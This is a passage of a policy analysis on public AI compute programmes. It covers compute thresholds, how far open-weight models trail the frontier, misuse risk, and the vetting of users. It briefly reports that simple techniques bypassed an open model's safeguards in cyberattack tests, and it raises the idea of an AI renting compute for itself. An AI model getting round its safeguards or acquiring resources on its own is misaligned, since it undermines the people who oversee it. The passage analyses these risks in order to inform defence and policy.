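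The simple version of the theory assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax this assumption, because a developer can publish its model's parameters or a thief can steal them. Others can then use the model without waiting years for training to get cheaper.

### What public awards could train

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra rules or reviews apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. California's 2025 law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither law bans training above its threshold, but the thresholds show roughly how much compute legislators consider large.

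At 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, British awards compare with the European threshold as follows:

| Compute | GPU-hours | Total FLOP | Percentage of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.1% |
| Smallest award in the AI open access call | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Largest award in the call | 1.4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| The whole call | 8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 110% |
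| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 670% |

No single winner could get near either threshold. Five winners of the largest awards could only just reach 10²⁵ if they trained one model together, and reaching 10²⁶ would require all of Isambard-AI for about 18 months.

Shenzhen's largest voucher supports about as much computing as the largest British award, since a 20-million-yuan contract would buy about 1.4 million GPU-hours at $2 each.

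### What the thresholds miss

The thresholds count only training compute, but someone who downloads a finished model can do a lot of harm without training anything. Public awards could therefore be dangerous even though they fall far below the thresholds in these comparisons.

For example, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla had published security fixes for Firefox but hadn't yet shipped them to users, and the model worked out from each fix what the flaw was and how to exploit it. An attacker could then have read a victim's files and saved passwords just by getting them to load a web page.

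Such an attack costs $1,000, which would buy about 500 GPU-hours at $2 each. The largest British award could cover 2,800 attacks of that size, though it provides only 20 percent of the compute needed to reach the European threshold. The *AI open access call*, however, sets usage quotas over the life of each project, so a recipient couldn't use a year's hours in one weekend. The quotas are meant to keep access fair and predictable, but they also limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once.

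Altering an open-weight model is cheap too. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. If a model uses 50 billion parameters at a time, training it further on 100 million tokens takes

6 × 50 billion × 100 million = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 21 GPU-hours

Large models run less efficiently than assumed here, but even ten times as many hours would be about 2 percent of the largest Gateway award.

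Some specialised models also need little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is about 70 GPU-hours on an H100. They worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An award of about 71,000 GPU-hours would reach it, and the British call, which lists engineering biology among its priority areas, offers up to 1.4 million. Most of the biology projects will be harmless and some will save lives, but a reviewer who checks only whether a project stays below 10²⁵ FLOP would miss the ones that need closer review.

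Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given language model has halved every nine months, the rate estimated for image recognition, then matching a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 would now take about 1/32 as much, or roughly 220,000 GPU-hours. The largest British award would be enough to do this six times.

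Few people still worry much about GPT-4, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models. In a little over four years, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2 × 10²⁴, the size of the largest award. If awards also grow as fast as the government plans to expand AIRR, the largest award would be enough in about two and a half years.

### How far open-weight models trail

Someone who wants a dangerous ability can wait for an open-weight model that has it, so they probably won't wait two and a half years for public compute to catch up.

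*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4, but the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

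Other estimates of the general lag are similar. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

These figures may be too low, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

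Open models' lag in cyberattack skills bears more directly on risk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2, stalled around step 11, about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier had got. The network had no active defenders, so the test probably overstates the danger these models pose to a well-protected company.

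The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would match the large jump in ability that two closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, made in April 2026. By September, the open model GLM-5.3 could do some of the same things. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but didn't work on the safeguarded Claude models they tried.

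Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model and so has an interest in making open ones look reckless. Their account of what GLM-5.3 can do is still plausible, since Ament and colleagues found much the same. But that doesn't mean GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that would put it level with the best closed models at the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

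Models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier AI within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. After that, a limit on public GPU-hours does not stop an individual from running such a model at home.

A public programme could shorten the lag by training a better open-weight model than any company has released. A Swiss public consortium has already trained a model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, data and training code, according to Mozilla. But present awards are much too small to train the world's best open model. A programme with a machine many times larger would need to decide in advance whether recipients may publish the models they train.

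### What attackers already use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the attackers combine software built for testing a company's own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers let people use a model's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, without dealing with the supplier, so the supplier may not know who is sending the requests.

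Attackers therefore already have two cheap ways to use models without applying for public compute. AISI estimates that one attempt at its 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who can pay that has little reason to write a research proposal, review five other people's proposals and wait weeks for a named account on a government supercomputer.

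Public compute could still add to the resale market. If a programme gives people credits for a closed model, some may sell their access, as they might under universal basic compute. Supercomputer time is harder to sell discreetly, because the buyer has to log in and run their own code on the operator's machine. Programmes that give out model credits therefore have more reason to watch for resale than those that give out GPU-hours.

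Public awards of computing power make the most difference to misuse that costs roughly between a few thousand dollars and a few million. Almost anyone can pay for less expensive misuse without an award. Awards are too small to fund more expensive misuse, and a hostile government would have its own machines anyway. Within that range, an award might give a recipient something they couldn't otherwise afford, such as a large specialised model in biology. The recipient would also have to pass as a scientist, which would exclude most dangerous people but not those who are scientists.

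### The risks of keeping compute concentrated

Restricting access has dangers too. Only a few developers rent or own enough compute to build the leading models. If Pilz and colleagues are right, those developers will be the first to have each new ability and, for a while, the only ones. They could then sell it, use it themselves or keep it secret.

Even a short lead can matter a lot in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss. Pilz and colleagues give trading, lawsuits and competition for attention as examples. Elections and espionage work similarly, so a company or government only months ahead might gain political power and keep it long after others catch up. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a company can also keep dominating a market after losing its technical lead, because customers have built their work around its products.

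Concentrating compute also makes mistakes harder to catch. A developer may not notice a dangerous ability before releasing a model, and commercial pressure gives it a reason not to test thoroughly. If only its own staff have the compute to study how such models work, outsiders may not learn of the problem until it causes an accident.

More frontier developers would make it more likely that at least one of them is reckless. Developers could agree to pause if they found an ability too dangerous to release, but Pilz and colleagues think this would probably work only while few of them had it. Fifty frontier companies would spread power more widely than five, but it would be much harder to get them all to pause.

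This dispute is mostly about the number of companies at the frontier, and public research clouds are currently too small to affect that number much. An award of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP won't create a reckless new rival to OpenAI, as some people fear, or loosen OpenAI's hold on the market, as others hope.

Public compute can do more for critics and defenders, who don't need to match the leaders' budgets. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which making models behave as intended is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today". That claim is one of the founding theses of their new research organisation, and it follows from their view that human institutions will determine how fast AI changes society. An earlier essay by two of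 them, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet in this respect.

Widening access may lower risk by increasing the number of people looking for problems. Suppose each independent group that studies a widely used model has a 5 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one group finds a flaw would be 23 percent with five groups and 98 percent with 80. The real improvement would be smaller, because groups with similar training tend to look in the same places. Finding a flaw helps only if someone can fix it, which is easier for a closed model than for an open one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

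The evidence that compute helps defenders is mixed. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This shows that early access can be very valuable, but these organisations were using a closed model through a controlled interface, which a grant of GPU-hours wouldn't have given them.

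NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. An attacker loses little if an automated tool crashes the target's system, but a hospital can't let such a tool experiment on its patient records. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

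The NCSC also thinks that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. A hospital that hasn't installed last year's updates would get little from 10,000 GPU-hours. A group of volunteers who maintain widely used software might get a lot, since they could search their own code for flaws before somebody else does. At $46 a run, even they may need skilled people more than compute. So a programme that wants to help defenders should probably pay for staff and early access to models along with the hours. (How much compute safety researchers need is a separate question, because some of their experiments involve training models.)

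### A model of benefit and danger

A small model with invented numbers can show when wider access serves both fairness and safety. A programme has 8 million GPU-hours to give out in equal shares to n recipients. The benefit from each share rises ever more slowly with its size:

benefit of one share = √(GPU-hours ÷ 100,000)

So 100,000 hours produce one unit of benefit, 400,000 produce two and 1.6 million produce four. The total benefit is n × √(80 ÷ n), or √(80n), which grows as the programme includes more people.

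Danger works differently. Below a certain amount of compute, a recipient can't do anything dangerous. Above it, each recipient adds an expected harm of five units, which is the chance of misuse multiplied by the damage. The table subtracts this harm from the total benefit, first with a danger line of a million hours and then with a line of only 500:

| Recipients | Hours each | Total benefit | Net benefit, line at 1 million hours | Net benefit, line at 500 hours | Line at 500 hours, award decisive in 1% of misuse |
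|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 8.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 20 | −5 | −5 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 400,000 | 40 | 40 | −60 | 39 |
| 80 | 100,000 | 80 | 80 | −320 | 76 |

If 8 million hours are split equally and a recipient needs a million to do something dangerous, going from one recipient to five raises the risk, because all five have enough. Going from five to 20 removes the danger and doubles the benefit. Equal shares serve both aims when there are more than eight recipients, because each then gets less than a million hours.

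If only five applicants qualify, the programme can cap each award just below a million hours. The cap reduces the total benefit from 20 to about 15.8, but it prevents 25 units of expected harm and leaves 3 million hours for other uses.

The line really applies to all the compute a recipient has, including their own. A laboratory with 950,000 hours could cross it with a small award, while a teaching college with none would still be far below it. In this model, giving priority to the worst off is therefore safer than giving the same award to someone just below the line. (A laboratory already above the line could do the dangerous thing anyway, so giving it more adds benefit but no new danger.)

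The result depends on the benefit growing more slowly as shares get larger. That assumption seems roughly right across many projects, since Chen and colleagues found that ten times the hardware went with only a small rise in a paper's citation ranking, but it can be quite wrong for a single project. If a useful training run takes 1.2 million hours, 20 shares of 400,000 hours produce 20 unfinished models. The programme then has to choose a few recipients to get the full 1.2 million hours each, and its safety depends on checking who they are and what they do.

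#### Pooling

Ten people with 100,000 hours each can reach the million-hour line together. To guard against groups of ten, the programme has to keep every share below 100,000 hours, so it needs more than 80 recipients to use all its compute. In general, if k recipients might combine their shares, each share has to be below the danger line divided by k.

The size of k depends on the form of the award. Under universal basic compute with free resale, k could be in the thousands, and no useful share would be small enough. AIRR ties its hours to named projects on one machine, so its operators are more likely to notice if several projects start training the same model. Scientists often have good reasons to work together, so the operators shouldn't ban all pooling. A joint project could instead go through the review required for its total size.

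#### Cheap fine-tuning

Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, an attacker only has to run it or alter it. The danger line then drops from the compute needed to train a model to something like the 500 hours in the table. Every recipient has more than that, so shrinking the shares no longer helps. The harm grows with the number of recipients, which makes the 80 small shares, previously the best choice, by far the worst.

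But that calculation blames the programme for harm that would have happened anyway. The danger the programme adds is

recipients above the line × chance of misuse × damage × chance that the award made the difference

Most people who would want to carry out a $1,000 attack can already afford it, so the last term should be small. If the award makes the difference in one case in 100, the 80 small shares become the best choice again, as the last column of the table shows. They remain the best of the four options until that rate reaches about 13 percent. As attacks get cheaper, a cap does less to prevent them, but public compute also adds less to the risk.

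This is reassuring about ordinary cybercrime but much less so about a pandemic. If the damage were 100 times greater, an award that was decisive in one case in 100 would cause as much expected harm as is assumed in the table's fifth column, and the 80 small shares would again be the worst choice. A programme can therefore be lenient with most small awards and still be strict with awards of any size for a few kinds of biology.

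#### A falling threshold

Better algorithms lower the danger line even if nobody releases a model. If the line starts at a million hours and halves every nine months, it falls to 400,000 hours after about a year and 100,000 after two and a half years. In a programme with 20 equal shares, each share would start below the line, but the line would fall to the size of a share by about the end of a 12-month project, the longest that the British call allows.

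The programme should therefore base its cap on where the line will be when a project ends. For a 12-month project, that means just under 400,000 hours instead of a million. It should also review the cap at least once a year, and it can't simply raise awards whenever it buys a larger machine.

Such a cap works only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the ability. The computing power needed to get the ability then falls at once to the amount needed to run that model. A cap on public awards can't delay an ability for longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier, which is three to seven months in most of the 2026 estimates.

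## Vetting users: shared compute, reactor fuel and dangerous pathogens

A programme can offer people more compute if it knows who they are and what they are running. These checks take time and money, and most of the people checked pose no danger.

### More review for larger awards

In June 2022, while the NAIRR task force was still drafting its plan, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford advised it to make review stricter as awards grow (Heim and Anderljung, 2022, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). People with small awards would describe their project and sign a code of conduct, and staff would spot-check that their work matched the description. People with the largest awards would also go through a longer review, agree to rules on publishing their model and perhaps let outsiders look for flaws in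 it before it is published.

Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the thresholds at a fraction of the compute used in the leading training runs of the day. If a leading run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a threshold of 1 percent would be about 700,000 GPU-hours. The largest awards in Britain's AI open access call would exceed that, and the Gateway awards would fall far below it.

But such a threshold rises as companies train bigger models, while better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If leading training runs grow fourfold in a year, the threshold would rise from 700,000 to 2.8 million GPU-hours. If the compute needed for an ability halves every nine months, one that took 700,000 GPU-hours at the start of that year would take about 280,000 by the end. Heim and Anderljung partly address this problem by recommending different thresholds for different fields, since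 protein models need much less compute than language models.

They also wanted NAIRR to offer structured access to finished models, so that researchers could spend their compute budget on requests instead of hardware time. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 needed only about $24 of requests. Training PaLM, a Google language model of the time, cost between $9 million and $23 million. University groups could also share their own models through the same interface without publishing their parameters.

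Heim and Anderljung expected companies to become less willing to let people download their best models. The leading American companies did, but open-weight models now follow theirs within months, and an interface can't prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download.

The task force's 2023 plan adopted tiers mainly for data. It separated an open zone from a secure one for legally protected data and called for an ethics advisory board. It doesn't appear to have set a compute threshold for safety review. The pilot later offered finished models, largely because companies donated access to them.

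The ACCESS review criteria cover methods, the research plan, efficient use of the machine and fit with the applicant's grants, but not whether the resulting model could be dangerous.

### Identity checks at cloud companies

Know-your-customer checks could also cover people who rent chips without public support. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check their largest customers, much as banks do. The scheme would work like this:

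1. The government sets a threshold in total operations and revises it as training methods improve.
2. A cloud company verifies the identity of any customer who would exceed the threshold and keeps records.
3. The company reports customers who match the government's description of a high-risk user, and the government can order it to refuse them.

Cloud companies could use their billing records to work out how many operations a customer had run in total, without reading the customer's code or data. Because cloud companies can also close accounts, Egan and Heim preferred targeted checks to a ban on all Chinese customers. They thought a ban would push those customers towards other suppliers.

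The scheme is meant for frontier training and would do little about smaller threats. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $143 million, and no cloud company rents out that much compute without knowing who is paying. At that level, the main benefit would be that the government learned about the run too. Someone spending $1,000 on cyberattacks would be far below the threshold. A customer could also split a large run among several suppliers, so the suppliers would have to compare records. (Egan and Heim raise a stranger possibility, that an AI program might try to rent compute for itself. Requiring a real person or company behind every account would make that harder.)

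In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, whatever they spent, and report those training large models. The department hadn't finalised the rule when President Biden left office, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the rule's reporting requirement. No final rule appears to have followed. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but it didn't impose a general duty to check customers' identities.

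### Tiers and vetted users

A more recent proposal would screen people's access to models instead of hardware. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, divide AI systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Can people download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Sometimes |
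| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | No |

Regulators or an independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

A small model for designing proteins might score 1 for capability and autonomy, 2 for purpose and 3 for its field, which would put it in tier 3. Scoring models this way covers the specialised biology models that general compute thresholds miss.

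But the rule also covers many harmless systems. Toh and Jain put anything offered for operational use in aviation or financial markets in tier 3, so a simple program that predicts when an aircraft part will wear out would face the same restrictions as a frontier model. A better rule would require both a sensitive field and an ability to do serious harm in it.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that some developers will publish their models anyway. At the current lag, tier 3 would delay the spread of most abilities by only a few months, which can still be useful if defenders get access first.

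AI companies already do some vetting of this kind. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using certain models, and it accepts documents only from countries on its list. In February 2026 it began Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who do defensive security work. Anthropic's limited early release of Claude Mythos Preview was another form of vetting.

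A company can set up such a programme quickly and withdraw access if someone misuses it, but it may favour organisations it already knows over, say, volunteers who maintain widely used software. Public research programmes could help by nominating such people.

### The ACCESS case

ACCESS is a public programme that tightened its checks when it was already running. A US-based researcher must lead each project but can add colleagues abroad. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes the lead researcher responsible for vetting everyone on the project.

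The programme had started to tighten its rules before Congress got involved. In September 2025, ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) told users that their email address had to match their institution, which ruled out Gmail and Yahoo. A few days later NSF told the operators of its machines to exclude anyone associated with organisations on four federal lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations subject to special export restrictions. By then staff had removed eight users because of ties to the Entity List, according to ACCESS's minutes of September 30, 2025.

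On January 15, 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to NSF that Chinese institutions had obtained approved access and login credentials through ACCESS. The letter named the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close links to the arms industry. Moolenaar warned that these institutions might be able to train models on American H100s from inside China without an export licence.

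The letter's evidence was a menu on the ACCESS login page where users pick their institution. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* reports that journalists searched the same menu for "China" and saw dozens of universities. Their search confirmed the listings but did not show that anyone from those universities had used the computers.

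CILogon, the service behind the menu, supports more than 5,000 login systems worldwide and adds institutions automatically from a shared registry. So a university's name on the menu seems to mean only that CILogon can recognise its staff and students. To compute anything, they would still need an ACCESS account and a place on a project with computing time.

Moolenaar asked NSF for records that could settle the matter, including which Chinese institutions had received compute and for which projects. No public reply appears to say how many Chinese users there were or how many hours they used. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that wants tighter rules, admits that the extent of the access "remains unclear" in FDD's *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026). But the concern wasn't baseless, because the eight removals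 show that some people with ties to listed organisations had got accounts. (The Entity List covers many countries, so they may not all have had ties to China.)

NSF responded with much broader demands. On February 19, it gave ACCESS two weeks to plan a new system, according to ACCESS's minutes of February 24, 2026. Lead researchers would have to name all their international users, justify including them and attest that they were eligible. ACCESS would then check this itself. Lead researchers would recertify these users every year, and NSF would get a list of them every six months.

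According to ACCESS's minutes of March 3, 2026, the rules had previously concerned only certain countries but now covered all international users. Staff said they could disable more than 700 international users immediately. They also counted about 1,300 people with personal email addresses who had run jobs in the past year. The two groups may overlap, and neither figure is a count of suspicious users. The programme's council approved the plan on condition that staff start removing accounts with personal addresses straight away.

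In May 2026, the House Select Committee on China announced in *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* that NSF had closed the accounts of "a number of ineligible users". It didn't say how many there were or why they were ineligible. The closures may have removed people working for the Chinese military, honest researchers whose type of email address wasn't accepted, or both. The committee also welcomed the new certifications and six-monthly reviews, but ACCESS was still preparing its system for international users, according to its minutes of July 21, 2026.

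ACCESS doesn't own the supercomputers, and the centres that run them can create accounts themselves. Certifications can't prevent this, and staff admitted in March that they couldn't either. The Texas Advanced Computing Center had started a nightly audit to find accounts that didn't match ACCESS's records. Such audits are probably more useful than another declaration, since they show who can log in.

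Science gateways, which are websites for running standard analyses, are harder to fit into the system because many of them submit every user's jobs through one shared account. An ACCESS security specialist warned that the programme might have to shut some down or make every user register, which would defeat the gateways' purpose. ACCESS left gateways out of the new rules for now because their users have no direct access to the machines. That seems sensible, since a gateway for one kind of analysis is much harder to misuse than an open login.

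Keiser (2026), in *Protecting American Innovation*, told the committee in July that NSF planned to go further by prohibiting the use of its money for research with organisations on restricted lists. The ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a news report that SEJ reposted as *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

### Reactor fuel

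Governments have shared dangerous research materials before. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States helped dozens of countries get nuclear technology if they promised to use it peacefully. Many received research reactors, which produce neutrons for studying materials and making medical isotopes.

Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel with less than 20 percent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched and is impractical to use directly in a bomb. The first exported reactors mostly used low-enriched fuel. Suppliers later sent highly enriched fuel, often with more than 90 percent uranium-235, because it gave researchers more neutrons from a small reactor. A country or thief with enough of that fuel could use it in a weapon.

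Promises about peaceful use didn't stop India from making the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States.

In 1978 the United States began converting research reactors to low-enriched fuel. If the fuel goes from 93 to 19.75 percent uranium-235, engineers have to fit in

93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7

times as much uranium to keep the same amount of uranium-235. They developed denser fuels so that most reactors could do this without a complete rebuild.

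By the early 2020s, more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants had stopped using highly enriched uranium. About 70 had converted and the rest had shut down, some because they were old. Progress has been slow at the most powerful reactors. The National Academies found in 2016 that 74 civilian research reactors still used highly enriched fuel or planned to, including eight in the United States. American officials once hoped to convert the country's remaining reactors by 2014, but the target has slipped to the 2030s because the fuel they need isn't ready.

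Research has mostly been able to continue at converted reactors. They typically lose about a tenth of their neutrons or less, and some make up for it by rearranging the core or running at higher power. The University of Missouri, for example, plans to raise its reactor's power from 10 to 12 megawatts when it converts. It is harder to measure how much research was lost at the reactors that shut down, since some of their users could move to other machines.

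Countries with little money also converted their reactors to safer fuel. Ghana converted its small research reactor in 2017 and Nigeria did so in 2018, both with foreign technical help. The foreign countries that wanted the change paid much of the cost.

Structured access is the closest equivalent of low-enriched fuel for compute. It lets researchers do much of their work while making misuse harder, but some research can't be done through an interface. A 1992 American law allowed exports of highly enriched reactor fuel only if no suitable low-enriched fuel existed, the recipient agreed to switch when one became available, and the United States was working on one. A compute programme could likewise give hazardous projects hardware time only if an interface wouldn't be enough. It should then work on better interfaces, particularly for researchers who study how models work internally.

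### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 a man with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post, and the US Congress responded by controlling transfers of dangerous pathogens. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress also required any laboratory holding the most dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, and required the FBI to check everyone with access to them. Registered laboratories must have a security plan, keep detailed records and undergo regular inspections.

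In the best-known study of the effects, Dias and colleagues (2010) examined research papers on anthrax and Ebola. After 2002, the number of papers and researchers grew, and research didn't become concentrated in a few institutions. However, the amount of federal funding per paper rose two- to fivefold. Some of that rise probably came from the large budgets that followed the attacks, which also paid for new buildings and newcomers to the field, rather than from the licensing rules.

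We have no good public estimate of what licensing costs a small laboratory, but much of the cost is fixed. A laboratory with three scientists needs a security plan and a responsible official, just as one with a hundred does. Some institutions may give up their samples. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, before the new law existed, partly because guarding it would have been a burden. Those samples might have helped investigators trace the anthrax in the letters. The number of registered organisations also fell from about 290 in 2015 to about 230 in the early 2020s, but that includes closures and changes unrelated to cost.

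Identity checks also do little to stop trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist with authorised access to anthrax at an Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from, but the case shows why a programme should monitor how people use dangerous materials after approving their access.

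The rules exempt some laboratories and researchers from registering. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it reports the finding and destroys or transfers the sample within a week. Researchers can also keep small amounts of listed toxins, such as a milligram of botulinum toxin, without registering. The rules make no such allowance for living bacteria, because a tiny sample can grow.

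A small award of GPU-hours stays small, as a quantity of toxin does, but a dangerous model can multiply like bacteria because anyone who has its parameters can copy them. A programme could therefore exempt most small awards from detailed vetting but review any project that would create or alter a model with a dangerous ability, however little compute it uses.

### Where the precedents fail

The 20 percent enrichment limit for uranium depends on physics and hasn't changed since the 1950s. Regulators would have to keep revising any similar limit on compute. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and account for missing fuel, but they can't tell how many copies of a model exist.

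Pathogen rules apply to a list of named organisms. There is no equivalent list for GPU-hours, and one would work only for a few recognisable projects, such as training models on the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Cloud companies also have millions of customers to check, while licensing covers a few hundred American organisations. A ten-hour check is reasonable for a laboratory that works with Ebola but excessive for a student who wants one GPU for an evening.

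AI suppliers also have less control than reactor fuel suppliers did. In the early decades, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied most of the world's enriched fuel for research reactors, so together they could push other countries to convert their reactors to low-enriched fuel. American export tiers gave Washington some similar influence over chips, but they couldn't affect who downloads a Chinese open-weight model.

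### Who bears the burden

Checks that cost about the same for everyone burden small projects most, as scientific review does. An hour of vetting at £50 would add 14 percent to the cost of computing time for the Manchester air pollution project.

Small institutions can also struggle to prove who their users are. According to ACCESS's minutes of March 17, 2026, some couldn't let people log in to NAIRR with institutional accounts because they didn't belong to Internet2, a network organisation that charges a fee. Each student in a class of 30 then had to register separately, which one person described as a "nightmare". The students couldn't use Gmail accounts instead, because the new security rules had banned those. A programme that requires institutional accounts should pay for small colleges to get them.

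Good communication helps too. The Texas centre spent two weeks publicising a ban on personal email accounts and initially received only about ten requests for help. That suggests most users could comply without much trouble, although any who gave up and left wouldn't have asked.

International users face the most checks. Under ACCESS's system, the number of checks depends mainly on where people work, so a Chinese citizen employed by an American university can avoid rules that apply to a British citizen at Oxford. Staff also worried about foreign visitors who keep an American university's email address long after they leave. The system can therefore delay honest users abroad and still miss someone with a good cover story.

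The pathogen rules screen people by nationality instead. They bar most citizens of countries that the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. That is harsher on individuals, since people can change employer more easily than citizenship. Neither approach assesses a person's intentions, so both should allow appeals.

Even people who qualify may find that nobody wants to add them to a project. According to ACCESS's minutes of January 20, 2026, its staff decided that people who worked only for foreign institutions couldn't use its machines during training courses, though they could watch the teaching and practise on their own computers. NSF's planned ban would also make universities responsible for avoiding prohibited collaborations. The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant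 Compliance Risks* that mistakes could lead to claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who make false claims for government money. Steptoe sells advice on such matters, but the risk gives a college without a compliance office a good reason to drop a foreign colleague whose position is legal.

Independent researchers are worse off because under ACCESS, a retired or self-employed scientist in the United States can't lead a project or join someone else's. Toh and Jain's third tier is similarly open only to vetted organisations. Limiting access to organisations makes checking easier, since an employer can vouch for its staff and discipline them, but it excludes some of the people most willing to criticise AI companies and universities.

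A programme could check an independent researcher's identity document directly and offer a small award on a monitored account. Larger awards could require a sponsor, such as a professional society, and a record of using the smaller ones properly. This would take more staff time per person than relying on a university login, but probably few enough independent researchers would apply for a national programme to manage it.

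## How much compute should go to safety research

Public programmes have far less compute than the leading AI companies. By Epoch AI's estimates, if the five leading developers had moved 1 percent of the compute they were using at the end of 2025 to safety research, they would have added the equivalent of 11 Isambard-AIs.

Safety research is meant to make AI models less likely to cause harm. It includes training models to do what their developers intend (alignment), testing them for dangerous abilities, and finding ways to catch them misbehaving. It competes for chips with capability research, which makes models more powerful, and with running finished models for customers.

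### What companies have promised and reported

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far on aligning superintelligence over the next four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The compute was for a new team called Superalignment.

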